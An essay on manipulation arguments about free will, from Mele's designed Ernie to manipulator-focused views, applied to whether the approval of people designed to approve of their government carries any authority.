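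Many people who hesitate to excuse Ernie entirely will grant that his origin makes him somewhat less blameworthy. A hard-liner like Fischer can deny even this, and someone who thinks that Diana's involvement matters in itself can deny that the reduction extends to everyone else. In separate replies published in 2013, Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney instead argued that reduced blame does not show compatibilism to be false, because a compatibilist can accept that determinism mitigates responsibility. Andrew Khoury responded to Tierney with a parallel argument for compatibilism, which he considered just as powerful as Todd's, and Tierney wrote a further reply.

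Capes and Tierney seem to be right about what compatibilism requires, because a person who deserves half the usual blame is still responsible. But a compatibilist who gives this reply must accept that, if determinism is true, we have been blaming everyone somewhat too much.

It is also unclear what would reduce Ernie's blame. Montminy and Tinney think that Plum deserves less blame in Case 1 because the neuroscientists made it harder for him to do the right thing. He would refrain from killing for personal gain in only a small proportion of similar situations. This reason doesn't apply to Ernie, who has excellent self-control and finds it no harder to do right than his undesigned double does.

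Someone who doubts the designed residents' approval might likewise say that it counts for somewhat less, rather than for nothing. But on Todd's reasoning, if their approval counts for less in a deterministic world, the unplanned residents' approval also counts for less, by the same amount.

### Mickelson and constitutive luck

Kristin Mickelson, who published her criticism of Pereboom under the name Demetriou, thinks that Mele's original argument is invalid, meaning that its premises could be true and its conclusion false. At most, the premises establish that nobody who develops from a normal human zygote is ever free in a deterministic universe. Mele concludes that determinism *precludes* freedom, which Mickelson takes to mean that people are unfree because of determinism. That does not follow, because people in a deterministic universe could be unfree for some other reason.

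This is partly a dispute about words. If incompatibilism is just the view that nobody can be free if determinism is true, the premises support it, at least for beings like us. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, traces how Mele changed the conclusion. By 2013 he concluded only that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. She accepts that this version is valid but points out that it leaves open what makes Ernie unfree. She thinks that anyone who says determinism makes him unfree must show that it is the best explanation. Mele had hoped to do without a best-explanation argument, which he thought Pereboom had failed to provide.

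Mickelson proposes a different explanation, which she calls constitutive luck. People are subject to it when they act partly because of traits beyond their control. Nobody, including Ernie, chose the zygote they grew from. She takes the idea from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argues that people could be truly free only if they had made themselves the way they are. To do that, they would already need a nature to act from, and they would need to have made that nature too. There can be no first act of self-creation, so not even God could meet the requirement.

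If Strawson is right, it makes no difference to free will which laws of nature we live under. Deterministic laws just make the problem easier to see, because we can trace Ernie's act back to a zygote over which he had no control. Mickelson concludes that the story could support the view that free will is impossible in any universe and that determinism is no threat to it. She offers this as a reasonable way to develop the argument and admits that a full defence would take more work.

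Gabriel De Marco tried to defend the original conclusion by adding the premise that an ordinary person could act freely in some possible universe. Mickelson replies that this still doesn't explain why people in deterministic universes are unfree. She is right, but the added premise does exclude Strawson's explanation, because if constitutive luck were enough to take away freedom, nobody could be free in any possible universe. A follower of Strawson, however, will reject the premise for this reason.

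Constitutive luck would affect both settlements equally. Neither the designed woman nor her double created the self she started with, so neither would be responsible for being content. Adding chance to their world would not change this. Kane thought undetermined choices could make people partly responsible for their characters, but on Strawson's view those choices would also come from a self the person had not made. The planner would therefore not have deprived the designed residents of anything the unplanned ones have.

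Anyone who finds this too sweeping can reject Strawson's requirement, since we regularly praise people for being generous without supposing that they created themselves. But this defence of ordinary people also applies to the designed residents. Constitutive luck is therefore no reason to discount only the designed woman's approval.

### Does Diana need perfect foresight?

Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future from the past and the laws of nature. Deery and Nahmias argued in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023) that nobody inside a universe with laws like ours could do what Diana does, even if those laws are deterministic. Information cannot travel faster than light, so an event too far away for Diana to know about when she makes the zygote can still affect Ernie thirty years later.

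They give the example of a chain of 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall and then switch on a "Happy New Year" sign. Just as you tip the first domino, radiation from a solar flare leaves the sun. It reaches Earth about 500 seconds later and disables the switch, and no information about the flare could have reached you beforehand. Diana faces the same limit on what she can predict, but on a larger scale. In Deery and Nahmias's version, she designs a man named Manny to steal $100 from a wallet he will find in the street. But aliens thirty light-years away may be sending a message to Earth as she works. When it arrives, Manny might stay at home to watch the news and miss the wallet.

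Diana could escape this limit if she lived outside the universe or had created all of it. Deery and Nahmias reply that incompatibilists would then be relying on something besides determinism. Incompatibilists would also have to explain how she acts on the physical world, and their argument might show only that a divine planner threatens freedom. Diana could instead watch Manny throughout his life and intervene whenever he strayed from the plan, but this would make him less like the rest of us, because ordinary determinism involves no such monitoring or correction.

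Philosophers often learn from impossible cases, and Pereboom says his own are meant only to make determinism vivid. Deery and Nahmias reply that we learned what manipulation is from real people, who interfere with our reasoning or adjust their tactics as they go. They see little reason to trust our reactions to a manipulator who could not exist in our world. This is a fair warning about relying on intuitions, but it also applies to their own intuitions about the weaker versions of Diana.

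On a view that goes back to Hume, laws of nature summarize what happens over the whole history of the universe and do not make anything happen. Mele concedes that if this view is right, Diana could not use the laws to deduce what Ernie will do.

The argument probably doesn't require Diana to be certain of what Manny will do. De Marco and Cyr note that anyone who still excuses the manipulated person when there is a small chance that he will pass out may think that manipulation arguments can succeed without perfect prediction. Deery and Nahmias object that a Diana who just gets lucky doesn't control anything, and that people will be much less inclined to excuse Manny. Their objection seems right if she makes a zygote at random and waits to see what happens. It is less convincing if she has compared thousands of possible zygotes and chosen one that is 99 per cent likely to produce a thief. If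 Manny then steals the wallet, it would be strange for his freedom to depend on the remaining 1 per cent chance that he wouldn't.

The planner of the designed settlement needs even less foreknowledge. A news bulletin can affect whether a man steals a particular wallet on a particular day, but a settled liking for one's government should survive many such surprises. The planner also only has to forecast approval across the population, and can be wrong about individuals. If 300 of the 10,000 residents dislike the administration, the other 9,700 still approve of it because the planner chose people who probably would.

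## The argument restated for values and approval

Plum and Ernie raise a question about responsibility for acts, whereas an argument about the designed residents has to concern the authority of their approval:

1. The approval of people designed to approve has no authority.
2. No difference relevant to authority separates values people have by design from values they have from blind causes.
3. So the approval of people shaped by blind causes, ourselves included, has no authority either.

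Premise 1 is the design premise and premise 2 is the no-difference premise. Because parents and teachers direct some of the causes that shape us, the conclusion applies to actual people only with a small extra assumption. The assumption is that if neither design nor blind causes can give authority to approval, a mixture of the two presumably can't either.

This argument is adapted for the settlements rather than taken from the literature, but most of its parts have precedents. Skinner's complaint about the critics of *Walden Two* comes close to the no-difference premise. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, observes that Diana does not at first seem relevantly different from Ernie's parents and schoolteachers, who also shaped him on purpose and without his consent, though he then argues that there is a difference.

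### Four steps from control to culture

Mickelson's chapter in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017) explains how intermediate cases support an argument like Pereboom's. Each new case removes one feature that might have explained the verdict on the earlier ones. If the verdict stays the same, that feature was irrelevant. The series has no set length, so a defender can add a case whenever a critic proposes a new difference. A series about approval can use four versions of the woman who says she is content because the streets are safe and the clinics work.

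In the first version, an operator presses a button whenever a woman starts to think about the administration, and a device in her brain biases her reasoning so that she approves of it. In the second, she is the designed resident, whose planner chose her genome and early surroundings and then left her mind alone. In the third, nobody chose her genome, but a strict school trained her to admire the administration before she was old enough to question it. In the fourth, evolution and ordinary culture produced her approval, as in the unplanned settlement. The last three women have the same adult psychology.

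Intuitions probably shift most between the operator case and the planner case. If the clinics closed, the operator could press the button again and the woman would find something else to praise, whereas the designed woman could get angry and change her mind. A defender of the series can narrow this gap by supposing the operator presses the button only while the clinics are working, but then the operator is judging the clinics and the woman is repeating his verdict.

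Moving from the planner to the school should make the woman's history more normal, yet some people will find the school worse. The child already existed and might have become a dissenter, so her teachers may have had something to suppress, whereas the planner had nothing to suppress. Blackford (2016), in *Genetically engineered people*, endorses Mark Walker's thesis that there is no moral difference between genetic and environmental interventions that make children more likely to develop virtues such as truthfulness and justice. This thesis would make the step from planner to school easy, but it offers only modest support here because it compares ways of encouraging virtue, and admiring the government is not obviously a virtue. It also doesn't settle how much weight the children's later opinions deserve.

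In the school case people set out to produce her approval, but in the ordinary culture case nobody does. Anyone who discounts approval because somebody set out to produce it will therefore not discount it in the ordinary case, just as some of Pereboom's critics reject the move to Case 4. Still, most real schools teach some respect for their country's institutions, and few adults think this makes their own opinion of those institutions worthless. Someone who starts from that judgement can work backwards through the cases, as McKenna did with Plum, and become more willing to count the designed woman's approval.

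### Three responses

A hard-liner denies the design premise and counts approval equally in both settlements. Frankfurt's view of freedom suggests this position. De Marco and Cyr quote him as holding that how autonomously a person chooses does not depend on the origin of the conditions behind the choice. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, examines this view through Greg Egan's "Reasons to Be Cheerful", a story about a man with engineered preferences. The hard line is attractive if it means that designed people may run their own lives, but much less so if it means that the planner may use the contentment of 9,700 residents to excuse giving them no vote.

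Soft-line respondents deny the no-difference premise, discounting the designed woman's approval but not her double's. Because the two have matching psychologies, the difference has to lie in their histories or in their relations to other people. In *Against Willing Servitude*, a paper on whether people may create AI systems that want to serve them, Bales (2024) takes this line about autonomy. He grants that human desires also have external causes, but adds that nobody created us as tools. He also doubts that design alone impairs autonomy. On a view like his, a planner who wanted docile subjects would raise a worry that one who wanted the residents to flourish might not.

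Accepting the conclusion means that approval counts for nothing in either settlement. An elected government could no more cite its popularity than the planner could cite the residents' contentment. Disapproval has the same kinds of causes, so a dissenter's complaint and a reader's horror at the designed settlement would lose their authority too. Judging the administration by its results, such as the number of deaths in the clinics, would not avoid the problem, because caring about those deaths is also a value acquired from causes.

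Few people will accept this, and most will instead reject one of the argument's premises. Those who accept it can appeal to constitutive luck, which affects all four women equally.

### Different senses of authority

The argument is valid only if "authority" means the same thing throughout. Someone can easily accept each premise in a different sense without noticing.

Suppose it means justifying consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines the validity of consent, which supports the design premise. But the no-difference premise looks weak in this sense. A surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees because he has an easygoing temperament, provided he understands the operation. She may not operate on one whom she drugged into agreeing, even if both men feel the same way about it. The difference is that in the second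 case the person who needed permission arranged to get it. The planner did this too, whereas nobody in the unplanned settlement did.

If authority means personal authority, the no-difference premise now seems true, because a doctor has no more right to override the designed woman's refusal of a blood transfusion than her double's. But the design premise now seems false, because the doctor must respect both refusals.

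Approval is evidence that the world is good only if it responds to how good the world is, and blind causes don't automatically make it more responsive than a planner would.

A reader might therefore accept the design premise while thinking about the planner's excuse, accept the no-difference premise while thinking about the doctor, and conclude that nobody's contentment is evidence of anything. Both judgements could be right without supporting the conclusion. To use the argument properly, someone has to defend both premises in the same sense, and the cases of the surgeon and the doctor suggest that this will be difficult.

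Garnett similarly separates freedom from responsibility in the original debate. Most writers on manipulation discuss freedom only as something that moral responsibility requires, but he thinks that freedom, understood as not being subject to foreign wills, also has a value of its own. Another person's will is foreign to someone only if she would repudiate it if she knew about it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit, for example, is not subject to the hypnotist's will, even though hypnosis is not rational persuasion. Garnett thinks that Ernie has less of this freedom than ordinary people do, but that responsibility does not require it. He therefore takes a soft line about Ernie's freedom and uses it to support a hard line about his responsibility.

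Under Garnett's test, the designed woman's failure to object counts only if it does not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. She could read the planner's files and still approve, but if he also designed her to welcome the project, we cannot conclude from her approval that his will is not foreign to her.

### Why determinism is not needed

Garnett distinguishes two versions of the manipulation argument. In the narrow version, a manipulator controls an act infallibly, down to its smallest details, which is possible only if determinism is true. In the wide version, she only makes the act very likely.

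The wide version depends on two claims that compatibilists and many libertarians accept. The first is that a free choice must depend partly on the person's motives, since a choice unconnected to anything she cares about would be a kind of mental spasm. She may have chosen some of those motives, but only because of earlier ones, and nobody has made an infinite series of choices, so some of her motives must be unchosen. The second is that an act can be free even when motives make it extremely probable, as when duty, self-interest and inclination all favour it. If both claims are true, a manipulator can supply the unchosen motives and rely on the person to act on them freely.

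A libertarian can avoid the conclusion by rejecting either claim, and Garnett counts Kane's view as a rejection of the second. This is harder for approval than for choice, because people don't usually choose to approve of a clinic. A woman who cares about her children's health and sees the clinic treat them well will tend to approve of it, and this doesn't look like a defect in her approval.

The planner's forecast for the whole population doesn't depend on determinism either. If each of the 10,000 residents independently has a 97 per cent chance of approving, the number who approve will almost always fall between 9,650 and 9,750, even if nothing in the past settles what any particular resident will think. Residents who talk to one another are not independent, so a scandal could spread and upset the forecast. The planner would face this practical problem in a deterministic world too, unless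 he could foresee the scandal.

### Manipulation with open alternatives

Philosophers use "parallel cases", such as Paru's, to test whether manipulation is a problem for libertarians as well as compatibilists. The victim in these cases has alternatives that the past and the laws of nature leave open. If the victim still seems not to be responsible, having those alternatives was not enough for responsibility.

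The philosopher Matt King used such a case to pose a dilemma, which Cyr sets out and criticizes in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. King imagines two businesswomen, Ann and Beth. Ann is ambitious but also cares about other people. Beth is moderately ambitious and moderately caring until manipulators give her Ann's conflicting motives. On her way to work Beth sees a mugging, and it is undetermined whether she will stop to help. King intends Beth to satisfy Kane's conditions for a free choice.

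King poses a dilemma for libertarians who use manipulation cases against compatibilism. They can give a reason why manipulated people are not responsible, or they can rely on readers' reactions. If the reason is something special about manipulation, ordinary determined people differ from the victims and the argument fails. If the reason is that people must be the ultimate source of what they do, in a sense that determinism excludes, the libertarian has assumed the incompatibilism the argument was meant to prove. If the libertarian relies only on reactions, King thinks readers will react to Beth in the same way. Ordinary people also begin with values they have not yet made their own. King therefore argues that, if there is no difference between "engineered values and ordinarily acquired ones", the threat to responsibility extends to ordinary action even in an undetermined world.

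The philosopher Neal Tognazzini replied that libertarians can use manipulation cases to motivate the requirement about sources rather than assume it. Cyr thinks they can also rely on reactions. A sceptic like Pereboom need not worry about Beth, because he already doubts that anyone is responsible. Beth is also about as likely to help as to walk on, so it is unclear that anyone has manipulated her into either. Cyr's main objection is that ordinary people in an undetermined world can spend decades reconsidering the values they started with, and those values need not make any particular later act likely.

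King's dilemma also applies to the design premise. If designed approval has no authority because a planner arranged it, the no-difference premise is false. If it has none because the woman did not choose her first values, then by the same rule no one's approval has authority, and the planner adds nothing to the argument. Cyr's main objection is less help here than it was against King, because if temperament and surroundings made approval just as likely in the unplanned settlement, both groups had the same chance of reconsidering their values and coming to a different view.

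Paru and Beth had other values before anyone manipulated them, so neither is much like a designed resident. De Marco and Cyr know of only one undetermined case of original design, which is Cyr's own in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*. In an undetermined universe, Diana makes a zygote that she knows will give Ernie the values she wants. Those values make his life more likely to follow her plan, but they don't guarantee it. He faces real choices between duty and self-interest. Diana secretly steers his life, once making him ill so that he misses a party where he would have met the love of his life, and she will obliterate him if he ever departs from her plan. By luck, he does everything she planned.

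Cyr himself does not have the intuition that this Ernie lacks freedom or responsibility. But he argues that people who excuse the original Ernie have no principled reason to treat this one differently, so any problem that manipulation cases raise for compatibilism is also a problem for libertarianism.

Diana's interference shows why such cases are hard to build. Suppose she made the zygote and then left, and Ernie faced twenty open choices, each with a 90 per cent chance of going as she planned. The chance that all twenty would do so is only about 12 per cent. To make a detailed plan likely to succeed, she has to stay and interfere, but then readers who excuse Ernie may be reacting to the illness and the threat of obliteration rather than to his design.

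The planner of the settlement doesn't have this problem, because he needs residents to be generally content, not to perform a particular sequence of acts. A resident could go either way in twenty hard choices about marriage, work or religion and still like the administration. Someone who would discount her approval in a deterministic world would have little reason to give it weight just because her choice of work was undetermined. On Kane's view, the case would be different if one of her open choices was whether to care about self-rule, but the planner has a motive to prevent that choice.

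## A designer compared with blind causes

Anyone who discounts the designed woman's approval but not her double's will probably point to the planner, who wanted her to be content even before she existed. Kane thought this kind of reply was hopeless, but several philosophers have since tried to explain how a designer could affect a person's freedom. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, call these views "manipulator-focused" because the views attribute the victim's loss of responsibility to subjection to another agent's will. Such views can explain why neither Sweet Sally nor Ernie is responsible, whereas bypassing explains only Sally's case.

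### Diana as the source of Ernie's act

Deery and Nahmias developed one of the most detailed of these views in 2017, relying on a theory of causation called interventionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. Such a change, usually an imaginary one, is called an intervention. It gives the possible cause a new value without altering the background conditions or whatever normally produces that cause. If Ernie had decided not to act, he would not have acted, so his decision caused the act. Diana's decision passes the same test, because she would have made a different zygote if she had wanted a different event.

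Both decisions are therefore causes, and Deery and Nahmias compare how dependably each one predicts the act. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate the two measures they use:

- **Reliability** is how wide a range of changes to the cause lets us predict the effect, with the background held fixed. If an expert darts player aims at the bullseye instead of the triple twenty, we can predict where the dart will land. We can't do this for a beginner.
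- **Stability** is how well the connection survives changes in the background. Shooting someone in the heart and shooting someone in the leg can both kill if no doctor is near, but a passing ambulance would probably save only the second victim.

One causal connection is stronger than another if it does better on both measures. The source of an event is the earlier cause with the strongest connection to it. Deery and Nahmias add that a person is responsible for an act only if its source lies in her own psychology, in the capacities that compatibilists think are enough for freedom.

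Suppose that just after Ernie decides to act, his sister messages him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud of her that he forgets what he was about to do. His decision would then not lead to the act. But Diana would have foreseen the message and made a slightly different zygote, so her decision would still lead to it. Her decision is more stable than his, so Deery and Nahmias conclude that she is the source of the act.

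Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Natural selection is among the causes of what he does, because it shaped his ancestors and he would not have existed without that history. But nothing in his evolutionary past would have adjusted for a message from Mars, and a slightly different history would not have led in any regular way to a different act on the same afternoon. Bernie's decision predicts his act much better than any of these distant causes, so he is the source of the act even though determinism is true.

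In an example with invented figures, the circumstances could change slightly in 100 ways. Each man's decision would still lead to the act in 90 of these cases. Diana's decision would lead to it in all 100, but the ordinary formation of Bernie's zygote would lead to it in only 4.

Unlike natural selection and other blind causes, Diana would have used different means if the first ones were going to fail. This difference answers Kane, and it also explains why determinism alone need not put the source of an act outside the person.

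Tierney and Glick object that the two measures can conflict. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable, since changing it could change the method, the day or the place. The boss's decision is more stable, since he could hire someone else if the first assassin caught a cold. Neither decision is stronger on both measures, so on this account the murder has no source and nobody is responsible for it.

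Deery and Nahmias could count a decision as a source if it ranks first in either reliability or stability. But they admit that Ernie's decision is as reliable as Diana's, so Ernie, like Bernie, would be a source of his own act. They could instead decide by stability, but this would excuse the assassin. It could also excuse a distracted driver who hits a pothole, if the pothole would have caused a crash under a wider range of conditions than his inattention.

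A third possibility is that people can be sources of an act to different degrees. This seems more sensible, but it removes the difference between Ernie and Bernie, whose decisions are equally strongly connected to their acts. Diana is an additional and stronger source of Ernie's act, but that doesn't weaken his connection to it. Her share of responsibility would reduce his only if responsibility were a fixed quantity, and many philosophers think several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together.

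Oddly, under this account, the woman in the designed settlement could be the source of her approval or not depending on how well the planner forecasts, even if her thoughts about the clinics are the same. Suppose the clinics had been going to close. A planner with Diana's foresight would have chosen people who would approve anyway, so his decision would be the source of her approval. An ordinary planner would not have foreseen the closure, and she would have become angry. Her own opinion of the clinics might then predict her approval better than his decision does, which would make her the source.

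### Intentions, new ideas and tools

According to De Marco and Cyr, Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intended the person to do it and intervened to bring it about, and the person did not arrange for the agent to have this intention. An intention is effective, roughly, if the intended act happens. Ernie meets all three conditions and Bernie doesn't, so on this view Ernie deserves less blame than Bernie.

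It is hard to limit this principle to cases like Ernie's. If a friend tells a cranky man to eat a Snickers and he does, the principle implies that he is less responsible for eating it. Waller can reply that the reduction is tiny, but De Marco and Cyr point out that nothing in her principle explains why the reduction in Ernie's responsibility is much larger. Waller suggests that Diana intends everything Ernie does, but De Marco and Cyr answer that Diana could want him to perform a single act and not care about the rest of his life.

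A similar principle about approval would have the same problem. If a canvasser talks a woman in the unplanned settlement into approving of the administration, somebody has effectively intended her approval too. The principle would separate people who had been persuaded from people who hadn't, and most unplanned residents would probably have been persuaded.

Eric Christian Barnes thinks that full freedom requires a certain kind of creative capacity, which a person has only if there is some nearby possible situation in which she does something her community has not communicated to her. Diana counts as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. She has the idea of his act and intends him to have it, so when he acts he is following her idea. De Marco and Cyr don't see how she communicates anything by making a zygote. Even if she does, Barnes's condition threatens the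 designed residents' freedom less than Ernie's, because their planner has not thought of most of what they will do. For example, one of them might invent a new way of running the clinic's waiting list.

In Vihvelin's dilemma, Ernie's being Diana's tool either sets him apart from ordinary determined people or is no evidence that he is unfree. Marcela Herdova accepts the first option. She does not define a tool but lists features that tend to make one person the tool of another:

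- The user covertly makes sure that the person acts in certain ways, without the person's consent.
- The user has a vested interest in those acts.
- The person would not have acted that way, had that psychology or perhaps even existed without the user.
- The person would have done something else if the user had wanted it.
- The user bypasses the person's reason, leaves it only one option to recommend, or gives the person exactly the reason that suits the user's purposes.
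- The person has no similar influence on the user.

The more of these features are present, the more of a tool the person is, and Herdova thinks that enough of them can remove or at least greatly reduce the person's freedom. The designed residents have nearly all of them, though the manipulation isn't covert if the planner lets them read his files.

But Vihvelin's dilemma also applies to approval. Even if a planner uses a woman to keep the administration popular, she may be right about the clinics. She has good reason to resent him for using her. Someone who also wants to discount her opinion has to explain why his use of her makes it less trustworthy or less deserving of respect.

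Gideon Yaffe's main example is unusually close to the designed settlement. Someone confines a child to a dark room to make him docile and unlikely to try to overthrow a monarch. Another child grows up in the same conditions through bad luck. Yaffe thinks only the first has lost freedom to a manipulator, because the captor would have corrected him if he had started to become rebellious. Yaffe calls this tracking the result, and says it leaves the child with "fewer lives" to live.

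De Marco and Cyr object that manipulators need not stay to watch. Diana could die just after making the zygote, and people who excuse Ernie would still excuse him. De Marco and Cyr suggest Yaffe could reply that Diana did her tracking while she was planning. The designed settlement's planner also leaves after the start, so nobody will correct a resident who begins to dislike the administration. From birth onwards, that resident has as many lives open to her as her double has. Yaffe's view can distinguish between the two women only if choosing among possible people counts as tracking.

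Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, looks at how well a person's nature fits his circumstances. To control thirty years of Ernie's life, Diana has to make the zygote and also put it where Ernie's circumstances will, at every step, lead him to act as she planned. Schlosser describes the zygote and the circumstances as "rigged to fit together", which is not true of ordinary people's natures and circumstances.

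Schlosser does not think that arranging someone's circumstances always affects their responsibility. If Diana sets up a situation in which Eduard breaks a promise, and he is the sort of man who would have broken it anyway, he is still responsible. Schlosser judges the case differently if she arranges everything that formed Eduard as a child and everything that later transformed him. The designed residents fall between these cases. Their planner arranged their early surroundings but not the marriages, quarrels and bereavements that might change them as adults. Schlosser says that arranging only some formative and transformative circumstances may not matter, depending on the details.

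### Natalie and the random machine

Natalie was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night and gave her a killer's values. She wakes up, thinks about what she now wants, and kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to excuse her as they excuse Sally. A manipulator-focused view cannot excuse her, because no one manipulated her, and its defenders are often willing to say that she is responsible. Pereboom's undesigned machine raises the same difficulty.

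In their paper on prediction, Deery and Nahmias reply that a random force field does not manipulate anyone. It is like any other physical cause, because it would not have produced the same decision in different circumstances. They also think people are far less likely to excuse someone when no manipulator controls the decision. This is plausible for small influences, but harder to believe about Natalie, who lost all her kindness in one night.

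If Natalie is not responsible, her case shows that responsibility can disappear without a manipulator, but not that a designer makes no difference to someone like Ernie. The storm destroyed the values she had, which could explain why she seems innocent. If we remove the designer from Ernie's story, we get Bernie, whom compatibilists already hold responsible. So a person could consistently excuse Natalie because she lost her values and Ernie because Diana made him for a purpose.

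Xiaofei Liu's case of machine induction is more like an upbringing. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine emits at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine. The signals give him his character and values and prompt particular thoughts, but he happens to think like an ordinary person and meets every compatibilist condition. He then plans to kill White and does so. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, reports that Liu considers Plum responsible because he finds no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary person whose actions are determined.

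Liu uses the case against compatibilists who think manipulation undermines responsibility by bypassing the agent's capacities. If they excuse Plum, Liu argues, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic universe and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also do so when a manipulator sends the signals, which is the hard-line reply they wanted to avoid.

De Marco replies that Liu treats two different machines as one. The first suddenly replaces the values of a Plum who could not otherwise have wanted to kill White. Someone who relies on bypassing can excuse this Plum without excusing ordinary people, because determinism does not normally replace people's values overnight. The second machine has a much weaker effect, like a friend's provoking remark. In this second case Plum is responsible, and he would also be responsible if a person had sent the signals. De Marco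 doesn't consider this much of a hard line, since few people would find it counterintuitive. In many possible cases between these two, Plum's responsibility is reduced but not absent.

This is a good reply to Liu's dilemma. But De Marco is less confident about the version closest to the settlements, in which weak signals influence Plum throughout his life. He thinks Plum may well be responsible if a random machine sends the signals, but he is not sure what people will think if a manipulator sends the same ones. He points out that advertisers, product designers and political campaigns already push us repeatedly towards particular purchases and votes. Someone who would excuse Plum only when a manipulator sends the signals has to explain why this everyday influence doesn't excuse the rest of us too.

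Determinism affects everybody, whereas the usual manipulator picks out one person. *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022) argues that this difference matters because, when we hold people responsible, we treat something that affects only some people differently from something that affects everyone. A planner who designed 10,000 people would leave everyone else undesigned. But if a planner designed everybody, manipulation would affect everyone just as determinism does, and there would be no undesigned people to compare them with.

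### When the plan goes wrong

De Marco and Cyr's main objection to manipulator-focused views uses cases in which the manipulators make mistakes. In one version of Sally's story, a second neighbour sees her disposing of the body and she kills him too, which the psychologists never intended or foresaw. In another, she kills the wrong neighbour. In a third, the psychologists have the wrong address and alter Sally when they meant to alter a woman called Hallie.

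Anyone who excuses the original Sally will probably excuse all three. But nobody intended these killings, so neither Waller's principle nor Barnes's applies. Requiring only that an act resemble what the manipulator intended might help. This would cover the second killing in the first story, but it would not explain why Sally seems just as innocent when the psychologists never meant to manipulate her.

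The designed settlement could have a similar accident. Suppose a planner creates embryos that will grow into people who approve of a particular administration, but a courier delivers them to the wrong island. The administration there is much the same, and they come to approve of it, though nobody intended them to. If approval counted for less because someone intended it, theirs would count for more than if the courier had taken them to the right island. That is hard to believe, which suggests that any weakness in their approval comes from what the planner did to produce such people rather than from his getting what he wanted.

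Deery and Nahmias's account has trouble with manipulation that succeeds by luck. A beginner at brain surgery tries to turn a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer and succeeds by chance. His later patients die or become obsessed with petting penguins. Almost any change in the operation would have spoiled the result, so Nelida's own decision to kill has a stronger connection to what she does than the operation has. On their account she is therefore the source of her action, though she seems no more responsible than Sally.

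In a stranger pair of cases, Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for altering people's values. A coffee cup falls on the button while the machine happens to be pointing at Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. The machine alters her values, and she later kills someone. If Mac had never heard of Claudia, her decision is the source of the killing. But if he was already planning to alter her later that day, he is the source. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that her responsibility should depend on his plans, since the same accident changed her in the same way in both cases.

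Deery and Nahmias hold that Diana cannot form an effective intention about what Ernie will do unless she predicts perfectly. De Marco and Cyr disagree, because people often carry out long-term intentions without perfect prediction. They seem right, and by the same reasoning a planner can form an effective intention about what the residents will do even if the forecast is wrong about some of them.

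De Marco and Cyr think every existing view has some counterintuitive result, and they do not conclude that manipulator-focused views are hopeless. Bypassing explains all these accidents, but not why Ernie seems less responsible than Bernie. The designed residents are like Ernie in this respect.

### Optimisers, trait designers and benefactors

Real designers of future people might be less like Diana than these arguments assume. The table applies six accounts to three such designers, though the accounts themselves mostly do not discuss them.

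| Account | Optimiser without intentions | Designer who sets only general traits | Designer who wants only the person's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deery and Nahmias | Counts, if it would have compensated for obstacles | Does not count for particular acts | Counts |
| Waller | Does not count | Does not count for particular acts | Counts |
| Barnes | Does not count | Does not count for particular acts | Counts for acts the designer had in mind |
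| Herdova | Mostly does not count | Counts to some extent | Counts to some extent |
| Yaffe | Counts, if its search is a kind of tracking | Counts | Counts |
| Schlosser | Unclear | Probably does not count | Counts, if the fit is complete |

Suppose an AI system with no intentions of its own searches millions of combinations of genomes and early surroundings for the one that will lead to the fewest complaints. Nobody asked it to make people approve of the administration, but it selects a combination that produces people who like being governed, because they complain least.

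Waller and Barnes require another agent's intention, so on their view this system, like the weather, is not a designer. Yaffe does not require one, and discusses a robotic tutor that can track how a pupil responds to reasons but cannot intend anything. Deery and Nahmias's account does not need intentions either, since it allows even a lawnmower's noise to be the source of someone's failure to help a stranger. Their verdict on the system depends on whether it would have chosen different people if the clinics were going to be worse.

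Yaffe, like Deery and Nahmias, has the better answer here. It would be odd if engineers could restore the authority of the residents' approval by replacing a human planner with software that did the same job. But this answer also blurs the boundary between designers and blind causes. If rulers had killed rebels for hundreds of generations without thinking about heredity, natural selection might have favoured people who accept being ruled. It would have gone on favouring them through many changes of climate and diet. Such selection looks a little like tracking, though it works slowly and could not select people to suit a particular administration.

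If an engineer tells the system to maximise approval, she has the intention that the system lacks. Waller can then treat her as the designer and the system as her instrument, even though she does not know which people it will choose.

The designer of general traits makes people trusting and cheerful but does not foresee their particular actions. Deery and Nahmias describe a version of Diana who alters a zygote just to see what happens, and they deny that she manipulates anyone. Schlosser imagines a version who makes Ernie rational and self-controlled but does not foresee what he will do. Schlosser thinks that people undecided about determinism may well judge this Ernie free.

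The planner of the settlement is only partly like this. He doesn't know whom the woman will marry, so on most of these accounts she is as responsible for her marriage as her double is for hers. But he did foresee her approval. A more careful planner could avoid even this by designing trusting people and letting a colleague decide later who will govern them. At the time of the design, neither would have intended these people to approve of this particular administration. Yaffe's view deals with this case best, because it concerns a person's general pattern of responding to reasons. A designer who makes people too trusting to question any government has fixed that pattern without needing to know which government they will have.

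The last designer wants only what is good for the people she creates. Suppose she believes that they will be happiest if they don't care about politics, and so chooses people who won't. She intends their contentment as firmly as another planner might intend obedience. Waller's principle and Deery and Nahmias's account of sources make no exception for kind designers. Herdova's view makes a partial exception, because a designer with nothing to gain may have no vested interest in how people act. Bales would also find less to object to, since the designer did not create these people as tools.

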